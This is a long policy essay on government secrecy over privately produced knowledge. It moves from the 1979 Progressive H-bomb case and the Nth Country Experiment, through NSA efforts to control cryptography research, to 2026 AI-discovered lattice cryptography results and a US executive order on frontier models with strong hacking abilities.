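The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public, but argued that it could restrict public information that somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" if the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It also argued, in a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, that even Morland's "original work product" could be Restricted Data, because Congress had meant such information to be "classified at birth".

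Warren accepted much of this. Morland had needed skill to recognize which facts mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Most readers of *Life* could not have done that, so publishing the photograph did not make the number public in any useful sense.

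He was right that combining facts can create new knowledge, as much of science does. But the principle is very hard for a writer to obey. Morland could look up whether a given fact was in print, but only the officials he was writing about could tell him whether a combination of facts was secret. A writer who is better at drawing conclusions is more likely to break the law without noticing.

The ruling also rested on Warren's belief that the article explained three essential concepts, and that perhaps two had already appeared in print but the third had not.

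### What the editors had reason to believe

Under the Act, the government also had to show that the editors had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The editors denied this and argued that printing what a foreign country can already read gives it no advantage. Knoll was convinced that the article would benefit the United States.

Warren addressed the point in one sentence of his findings, which said that the defendants did have such reason. Zhang and Henderson, considering how the ruling might apply to AI models, read him as assuming that because the information was potentially harmful, the publisher had reason to think so. On this reading, the requirement protects almost nobody, since a court will reach the question only after finding that the information is dangerous.

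A somewhat better argument supports Warren's conclusion, though he did not spell it out. He found that the Energy Department's general counsel and Sewell had both told the editors, on March 1 and 2, that publication would help other nations, so the editors could hardly claim that the possibility had never occurred to them. But if an official warning is enough, the government can create the guilty state of mind just by telephoning the writer. Submitting a manuscript for review seems responsible, yet a writer who did so would be in a worse legal position than one who simply printed it.

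Warren did not want to issue the order. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, and before ruling he gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept mediation. The mediators would be two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, all of whom would need clearances. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, answered that the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren said he was disappointed.

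### The library shelves

The government's case for the injunction soon weakened. The defense learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, and that for several years anyone could have read them in the public section of the Los Alamos library. On June 11 the parties agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Meanwhile, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion* had printed their own articles on the subject.

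The defense asked Warren to lift the order. He heard the arguments in closed session and refused on June 15. He relied on an earlier appeals court decision that classified information is not in the public domain "unless there has been official disclosure of it." The theory is that readers discount a journalist's guesses but believe an official. Warren dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as vague speculation. The library reports were government documents, but he decided that releasing them by mistake was not official disclosure. Officials had taken them off the shelves once they noticed the error.

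This left the defense with almost no way to prove that a secret was out. Outsiders' accounts did not count because they were unofficial, nor did the official reports, because they had been released by mistake. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. That was surely the most important question, since the injunction was supposed to keep the information from foreign governments, which could use anything they had read whether or not a judge considered it public.

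Warren's position has some merit. An unnoticed report in a New Mexico library is less useful to a foreign weapons program than a magazine article with "H-bomb secret" in the title. But the government itself did much to publicize the article. By suing, it told every foreign intelligence service that Morland had got the important parts right. Norris Bradbury had seen the same danger in objecting to the Pennsylvania book.

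Four physicists who had worked for the defense wrote *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). *Beyond the H-bomb case*, an article about the book, argues that the court violated the Sixth Amendment by hearing the most important government testimony without the defendants present. That legal point is doubtful, because the amendment covers criminal trials and this was a civil suit. It was still strange to hear the testimony without the defendants, since the case was about whether they knew a secret.

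### The Hansen letter and the end of the case

A private letter ended the case. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois in August 1979. He gave his own account of how the hydrogen bomb worked and complained that prominent scientists had revealed as much as Morland without getting into trouble. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on September 16, and the government announced the next day that it was dropping the case.

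By the reasoning of Warren's June decision, Hansen's letter should have made no difference, because Hansen was not an official and was partly guessing. The government evidently disagreed. According to EBSCO's summary, it dropped the case because the information had appeared elsewhere. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, with the subtitle changed to "To Know How Is to Ask Why."

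The case was now moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect on the parties. The magazine had already appealed and wanted a decision anyway. Its own history of the affair, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, describes how it resisted the government's attempt to "abort a ruling". The magazine's effort failed, and the entire text of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, is the word "Dismissed".

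The case therefore left unresolved whether Congress can constitutionally make a private citizen's idea secret from the moment he has it. Warren had held that the Atomic Energy Act covered magazines and was not unconstitutionally vague or broad when applied to The Progressive. But his ruling was preliminary, so he had to find only that the government was likely to win. He also wrote that he would have granted the injunction even if the Act had not authorized it, because of the danger to the country. He therefore never had to decide the larger question, and an appeals court could have upheld or overturned his order without deciding it either.

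Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still serves as a precedent, while Zhang and Henderson point out that it is not binding. These claims are compatible because a judge faced with a similar case would certainly read the opinion but would not have to follow it, since it came from a trial court.

The government probably gained more than the magazine from the lack of a decision. It failed to stop the article, but the statute remained in force, so it could go on telling authors that their own work might be born secret. Some journalists were relieved too, since many in the press, according to Warren, had feared that the higher courts would side with the government and set a worse precedent. But the encyclopedia article *Born secret* records that Morland, writing in the *Cardozo Law Review* years later, compared the rule to a permanent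 gag order on nuclear ideas.

### Whether citizens needed the technical facts

Warren found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" of hydrogen bomb construction to debate nuclear policy. Morland thought citizens could not judge the weapons without understanding them. Neither is quite right, but Warren has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the debate requires technical details.

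People have made most of the important arguments about nuclear weapons without mentioning how they work. The General Advisory Committee's moral objection to the hydrogen bomb did not depend on its design, and neither did Bethe's. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, one of the largest American protest movements of its time, called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying weapons, and its supporters could understand that demand without technical knowledge. Senator Symington's questions were about numbers and locations, which a description of the inside of a warhead would not have answered.

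Fallout is the best example on Morland's side. Joseph Rotblat worked out that the Bravo bomb's design explained why it had contaminated so much of the Pacific. Critics of nuclear secrecy also argue that it hinders reporting on accidents, contamination and public health. People who live near a weapons plant have an interest in knowing what it handles, which depends on what goes into the weapons. But these neighbors, like fishermen in the Pacific, need to know which materials might reach them, and they can learn that without a full account of how a weapon's parts work together.

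But Warren's answer does not address Knoll's argument. Knoll wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work by showing that a freelance writer could get past it. Whether secrecy works is a policy question, and the article was the evidence. Without the technical portions, readers would have had to take Morland's word that he had found the secret, or the government's that nobody could have found it in public sources. The Pennsylvania physicists had lost their proof in the same way when they cut chapter 11.

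A student had made a similar attempt in 1976. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed much stronger safeguards on plutonium, since "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips's argument depended on only one fact about the design, that it would probably work. Voters could not have judged that from the drawings and would have had to ask a physicist.

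So the public mostly needed a trustworthy verdict on whether an outsider had succeeded. Independent experts could have given one without printing the details, if the government had let them report it. In the 1960s the government had run its own test of whether outsiders could succeed, under much better conditions than Morland's, and had told the public almost nothing about it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

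In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country with no access to secrets could design an atomic bomb. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts called the next one the "Nth country". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the stated aim of seeing whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design. The weapon had to be good enough to significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

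The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the project. The laboratory started the project with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for their calculations. They had to avoid classified information and record any possible leaks they came across.

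The supervisors had a committee of weapons experts monitor the work, but they let the physicists communicate with it only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions." Morland's interviews had no such safeguard, so the experiment is much better evidence than his article of what a person can learn from the open literature alone.

The three men also needed full clearances, although they were not supposed to see any secrets, because their own designs would be born secret.

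Dobson and Selden chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers later remarked that a real government might care less about interesting problems and more about quick results. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after three man-years of work by the report's count, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" on paper the following April.

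They spent months briefing officials. Dobson recalled that they learned they had succeeded only after their last presentation at Livermore, when James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the project's report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A machine shop could apparently have made the device from their specifications. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an airplane or a truck.

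This is impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Frank put the experimenters in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They had Livermore's computers, and they did not have to make plutonium, manage a factory or cast explosives. Nobody built the bomb, so experts judged the design from calculations and experience. The government has redacted the main conclusions and most of the technical discussion, so outsiders cannot check how the experts reached their verdict or how much of the design came from any particular source.

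The experiment was about atomic bombs. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing." The result therefore does not show that the hydrogen bomb, Morland's subject, was equally open. If anything, it gives some support to Warren's view that the hydrogen bomb was different.

Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department, the Joint Committee and several laboratories until the summer of 1968. Frank told these audiences that everything about the experiment was secret except that it had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. The Energy Department did not release even a censored version of the summary report until the 1990s. The two unclassified facts were nearly all a citizen needed to argue about secrecy policy, and officials could have announced them in 1967 without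 helping anybody build a bomb. If Phillips and Morland had been able to cite them, they would have had much less reason to run their own tests.

### What spies could carry away

The Soviet Union had spies, so it did not have to rely on open literature. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, one of several sources, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Army was about to test in New Mexico. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, on a new batch of about 3,000 pages he was reading in September 1944. A physicist who joined the atomic intelligence office after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

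So wartime secrecy failed against the country that mattered most before Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act. The information clearly helped Soviet scientists by showing them which approach worked. That alone would have spared them some of the dead ends that worried Warren. But it saved them less time than one might expect. Although they set out to copy the American bomb, and had some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

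The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, think this is partly because building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. The physicists who planned Los Alamos had assumed that designing the bomb would be the easy part, but they ended up needing several thousand people, many working on unforeseen engineering problems. The Soviet Union got the documents but had to develop the skills for itself.

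Other cases fit the pattern. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. Dennis adds the case of Pakistan in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the Pakistani program.

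Dennis's most striking example is Livermore. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed badly. One did not knock down the tower that held the device. These failures are weaker evidence than they look because, as Dennis says, the Livermore group was deliberately trying new designs and materials. Los Alamos might have failed with them too.

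MacKenzie and Spinardi are mostly concerned with the work of turning a design on paper into a bomb that explodes, so the Nth Country Experiment, in which three beginners produced a workable design, contradicts them less than it seems to. Frank, who knew the experiment better than anyone, agreed that this work was the difficult part, and mocked the postwar belief that one could pass the secret of the bomb to another country "on a few pieces of paper." MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and think that South Africa did this to some extent.

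If they are right about know-how, then censoring articles and books protects less than officials suppose. It restricts the knowledge that is easy to pass on and that spies can photograph. The rest is harder to pass on, and it stays with the people who have done the work even without a law. Dennis estimates that the United States had only fifty fully experienced weapon designers, even at the height of the Cold War.

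### What slowed the spread of weapons

The National Security Archive regards access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, rather than know-how, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The three physicists in the Livermore report had worked on weapon design, which was the cheaper part of the task. The report estimated that a small country would also have to spend about $60 million, in 1960s prices, on a reactor and processing plants, and then about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

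Secrecy may still have had some effect, because it also covered the production of these materials. Pakistan's program shows why that might matter. According to the news reports Dennis cites, its enrichment technology came from A. Q. Khan's work at URENCO, a European uranium enrichment company. That leak seems to have helped Pakistan more than the Chinese blueprint did, since enriching uranium is the hardest obstacle. But know-how limited what a buyer could do here too. Iraq was very successful at purchasing equipment but needed time to learn how to run it, and by its defeat in 1991 it had not produced enough material for a single bomb.

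Nobody can measure how long secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, because no nuclear power published its designs to provide a comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. There were about seven by the end of that decade, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had not admitted to having weapons. Secrecy may have helped keep the number low, but many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and the cost of the factories may also have helped.

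In 1979 Warren used a similar figure, observing that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one. He took this as a sign that the secret was hard to find. It is at least as likely that the other countries lacked the industry he had described a page earlier, or did not want the weapon. After Morland's article appeared, India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea claimed the same in 2017. Outside experts have doubted both claims, and nobody has shown that the article helped either country.

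The evidence supports a modest case for secrecy. Secrecy probably delayed some weapons programs, most plausibly by protecting the methods of producing fissile material, and a delay can be valuable if governments use it to negotiate or to cut off supplies. It did much less to protect the basic ideas of bomb design, which the government went to court over, because capable physicists could reconstruct them and spies could steal them. The Energy Department seems to have been slow to sort the useful secrets from the useless ones, since its first fundamental review of classification policy for nuclear weapons came in 1992, according to FAS's *A Look Back at Secrecy Reform*.

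## Cryptography research and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 2026

Congress never passed a born-secret law for cryptography, the mathematics of codes and ciphers, although officials once wanted similar powers over it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and for its first two decades few people outside it worked on cryptography. That changed after November 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people had to agree on a key before they could exchange secret messages. Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this. Their system, RSA,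 works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but seem very hard to recover from their product.

### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that anyone who sent cryptographic papers abroad without a State Department license might be violating the arms export rules, which treated ciphers as munitions. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the Senate intelligence committee later accepted this.

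The letter had some effect anyway. Hellman presented two papers at Cornell that his students had been due to give, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper to thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for it. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a license before publishing on cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

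The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office shows defense agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. This applies even if the inventor has never worked for the government or received its funding. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and spend up to two years in prison. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. Orders last longer during a national emergency. President Truman's emergency of 1950 was still formally in force in early 1978, so new orders then had no annual expiry. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation.

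In April 1978 two groups of inventors received secrecy orders at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both groups went to the press, and Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to Washington. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, conceded that the Davida order had been a mistake because the material was already in print.

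The same office handled the applications for Diffie and Hellman's method and for RSA at about the same time, and both became ordinary patents. The inventors had already published their ideas, so a secrecy order would have been useless. The Act was therefore used to restrict a voice scrambler but not the two most important inventions. It depends on inventors wanting a patent, and academics usually want to publish first.

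### Inman's case for controls

Inman then became the first NSA director to argue his case in public. In an October 1978 interview with *Science*, he mentioned the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research as a possible model. In a speech the following January, he said that critics thought the government had too much power over private cryptology, but he was concerned that it had too little.

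He feared that if researchers published strong ciphers, foreign governments could adopt them and the NSA would no longer be able to read their messages. He also feared that if researchers published ways of breaking ciphers, governments using weak ones would replace them. The second fear has no close nuclear equivalent. A country that reads about implosion still has to build a bomb, but a country that learns its cipher is weak can buy another one. The NSA could then lose a source of intelligence even if no foreigner learned how it had broken the code.

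This fear was reasonable, but outsiders could not judge how large the loss would be, because the NSA could not name the foreign systems it was reading without losing access to them. Inman was asking scientists to accept controls on the word of the agency that would run them.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members came mostly from mathematical, computing and academic societies. Baum was a co-chairman, and Hellman and Davida took part. The NSA's general counsel outlined a law that would have required review before publication for a core of sensitive information. The group preferred a voluntary system. In February 1981 it recommended that authors send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and that the agency explain any objection as far as it could. A five-member committee,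 two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, would advise on disputes, but authors would be free to ignore its advice.

Davida was the only dissenter. He argued that the agency had not shown that publication did harm, and that it could do its work without restraining outsiders. He thought even voluntary review would push researchers away from the subject at a time when banks and other businesses were starting to need good ciphers. He also doubted that anyone could define the limits of cryptography, which overlaps with number theory and much of computer science.

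Most of the members presumably thought that refusing any arrangement would lead to a statute, and they may have been right. Some authors submitted papers and the NSA rarely objected, so the review did little of the damage Davida predicted. The review also gave the agency little control. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

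### The 1985 directive and the open field

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that they should accept voluntary review in fields beyond cryptography, including computing and lasers, or face a public backlash over technology reaching the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, examined the problem that year and found that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology but that very little of it came from open university research.

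President Reagan largely adopted the panel's approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government had to classify it and could not create an intermediate category of restrictions for unclassified work.

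The directive has two important limits. It makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so it did not change the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act. It also defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research. That definition covers a university mathematician with a federal grant well, but probably does not cover a company that studies ciphers at its own expense with an unreleased AI model.

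Today public-key methods protect web traffic, online banking and software updates, and the US government chose its current standard cipher, AES, in an open competition that two Belgians won. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had also invented public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s, including a version of RSA in 1973, but Britain kept the work secret until 1997 and the public got nothing from it. IBM's designers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers in the 1970s, used it to strengthen the American encryption standard of 1977, and agreed with the NSA to keep it secret. Two Israeli researchers published the method independently around 1990. The secrecy probably preserved an advantage for some fifteen years, and it is one of the better cases for restraint.

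The NSA lost some of what Inman feared it would lose, since strong encryption is now widespread. But American companies and government agencies also depend on that encryption, and protecting them is part of the NSA's job.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

In late 2026 AI companies apparently made two kinds of cryptographic discovery, which press coverage often confused. One kind is public. On November 30, Anthropic released four papers of results that unreleased Claude models had found.

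The papers concern ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, if anyone built one. Two of the new "post-quantum" standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the ciphers faster but might help an attacker.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by independent cryptographers, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. Security would therefore rise much more slowly with *n* than experts had believed. But the standards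 keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the standards' smallest versions. Existing attacks need much less computation and are already infeasible in practice.

Anthropic had shared the results with several of these cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, and had also given drafts to the government. The wait led to rumors that something much worse was coming. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly assured people that Bitcoin was safe, and later asked why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me". His criticism was fair, because Anthropic could have said that deployed systems were safe without publishing any of the mathematics.

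### The two statements of December 2

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries to the government that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It did not identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), or say whether it meant Anthropic's discoveries.

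In this announcement the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a second statement on the same day, the NSA joined the National Cyber Director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in saying that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times article *‘Do not ignore this’* that it could not reconcile the two statements.

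The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit is already a problem for a message that must stay secret until 2040. The NSA was mainly addressing the owners of military and intelligence systems, who have many such messages, while the joint statement seems intended to calm everyone else. But a hospital or a bank could not tell from the two texts how worried to be or which of its systems to fix first.

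The NSA's technical guidance did not help much with that. The agency told operators to remove several algorithms, some widely used on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but it does not approve these for national security systems and did not say that anyone had broken them. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Whether or not the NSA intended this, listing several algorithms avoids pointing to the secret, which was Norris Bradbury's worry about the Pennsylvania book.

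Late that evening, eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move to the new standards. Their statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), does not mention any discovery. But the Associated Press's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." On December 3, the White House repeated the more reassuring assessment, CNA reported.

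The official record thus shows that more than one company disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use, but not that these discoveries differ from the ones Anthropic published. The main source for the claim that they differ is an unnamed American official in a *Wall Street Journal* story, which Hindustan Times ran under the title *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

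Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has partly confirmed it on the record. He told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and sound but posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie*, a summary of a German news report. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the discovery affected other algorithms in current use.

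### The reported request to pause

On December 3, *The New York Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small, separate team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Cornelißen wrote the next day that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

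Second-hand accounts disagree about how well supported the story is. Cornelißen writes that the *Financial Times* reported the same request, while *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the story rests on one outlet's reporting. Both say that the *Financial Times* traced the NSA's warning to unpublished results from the two companies, and that two of the newspaper's sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a very common version of RSA.

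The request apparently came some weeks before the public warning. According to Faisal's summary of a report in *The Information*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's models on problems that could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." It is unclear whether he was responding to the NSA or had reached that view himself. It is also unknown whether Anthropic complied.

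If the report is right, the NSA asked for more in 2026 than it had in 1981. Under the study group's system, researchers could work on anything, and the agency asked only to see their papers before publication. The 2026 request would stop most of the research itself. The *Times* also reported that the agency was using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeping the results secret. For a while, it might therefore know more about the weaknesses of public encryption than anyone else in the country.

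### Requests compared with orders

The first two columns of the table describe voluntary arrangements, and the other two describe statutes.

| | Voluntary review (1981) | Reported NSA request (2026) | Invention secrecy order | Atomic Energy Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Papers that authors choose to submit | Cryptography research at two companies | The invention in one patent application | All data in the defined subjects |
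| Duration | Until the author decides to publish | No end date reported | One year, renewable without limit | Until officials declassify the data |
| Appeal | Five-member advisory committee | None reported | Secretary of commerce | Request to the agency to declassify |
| Public notice | Published procedure | Unnamed sources in the press | Yearly totals, but not the inventions | Published statute and rules |
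| Penalty for refusing | None | None known | Loss of patent; up to two years in prison | Prison, if the discloser has the required state of mind |

A request has the advantage that a company can refuse it. It can also end as soon as the reason for it does, whereas secrecy orders tend to accumulate. About six thousand were in force in the early 2020s. Congress would have struggled to write a sensible cryptography statute in the few weeks available, and a hasty one might have lasted as long as the Atomic Energy Act.

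The informality also has drawbacks. An inventor under a secrecy order at least has a document, a mandatory review date, and a right to seek compensation. The public learned of the NSA's request only because someone talked to a reporter. A company that needs the government's goodwill may also not feel free to refuse, especially when the NSA has a role in testing frontier models. The four firms that gave up their private centrifuge research in the 1960s had also agreed voluntarily.

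Congress was not in a much better position than the public. Before Anthropic released its papers, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, had asked the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports their request. It also reports that Bill Wright, head of government affairs at a technology company, called for a formal process to evaluate and disclose cryptographic weaknesses found with AI. Such a process could set deadlines and specify who decides, which the reported arrangement apparently does not.

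### Silence while systems are repaired

There is a strong argument for keeping an attack secret for a limited time. Publishing a working attack on a common cipher helps criminals immediately, while owners of vulnerable systems need time to replace them. Security researchers accepted this long ago for software. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. He told the main suppliers privately, and they released fixes together that July. He had planned to explain the flaw a month later, but others worked it out and published it within two weeks. By then many operators had installed the fix.

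This kind of silence is much easier to defend than nuclear secrecy because its purpose will eventually be fulfilled. The public also learns quickly that there is a problem and what to do about it, as it partly did from the NSA's warning. An engineer can replace an old cipher without knowing how the new attack works, much as a voter did not need Howard Morland's diagrams to judge nuclear policy.

However, encryption takes far longer to repair than Kaminsky's flaw did. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the work. It can go faster, since Cloudflare responded to the new research by moving its own target from 2029 to the end of 2027, but some equipment will keep its old cipher until it is thrown away. A secret kept until every system is repaired could therefore have to last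 a decade. During that time, other laboratories will have models at least as good as the ones that made these discoveries. Two companies seem to have found something serious at about the same time, which suggests a third could too.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. While the details stay secret, it can use the weakness against foreign systems that have not been repaired. It might therefore want to keep them secret for longer than the repairs require, and outsiders could not easily tell. An independent panel with access to the findings could set a publication date and say whether the delay is still justified. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did something similar for the lattice papers, checking the results privately and then telling the public how dangerous they were. No such group has reported on the undisclosed discoveries.

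The argument for delay is also a much better reason to withhold the details of an attack than to stop the research. A pause of a few weeks may be sensible if every new result is another secret that could leak. But the people repairing the internet need to know which replacement cryptographic systems are sound, and they learn this by seeing capable researchers try and fail to break them. Anthropic's papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices this way. The review group asked AI companies to publish which attacks they had tried and which systems had resisted them, and only continued research can produce those results.

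## The unpublished US framework for frontier AI models, 2026

The NSA's reported request about cryptography applied to only two companies and one field of research. By then the agency had a broader role in AI. An executive order of June 2026 made its director responsible for identifying which frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) are exceptionally good at hacking. The rules for handling those models are in a seven-page document. The White House has shared its contents with several large companies but refused to publish them.

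### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos, which could find obscure flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's claim that the model had already found thousands. Anthropic gave the model to 50 organizations so that they could repair their own systems. When it proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security, but they also had a concern that had little to do with danger. The government wanted to use the model too, and officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and its existing users.

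President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3, which covers new models, takes up less than a page in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials sixty days to complete two tasks.

They had to develop a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

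Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. These partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to thirty days before the company plans to give it to its other trusted partners. News reports often described this as thirty days before release, but the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer. Politico reported that an earlier draft would have given the government up to ninety days.

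Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system. They can still restrict a model under some other law. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that disagrees with the NSA director's decision cannot use the order to challenge it in court.

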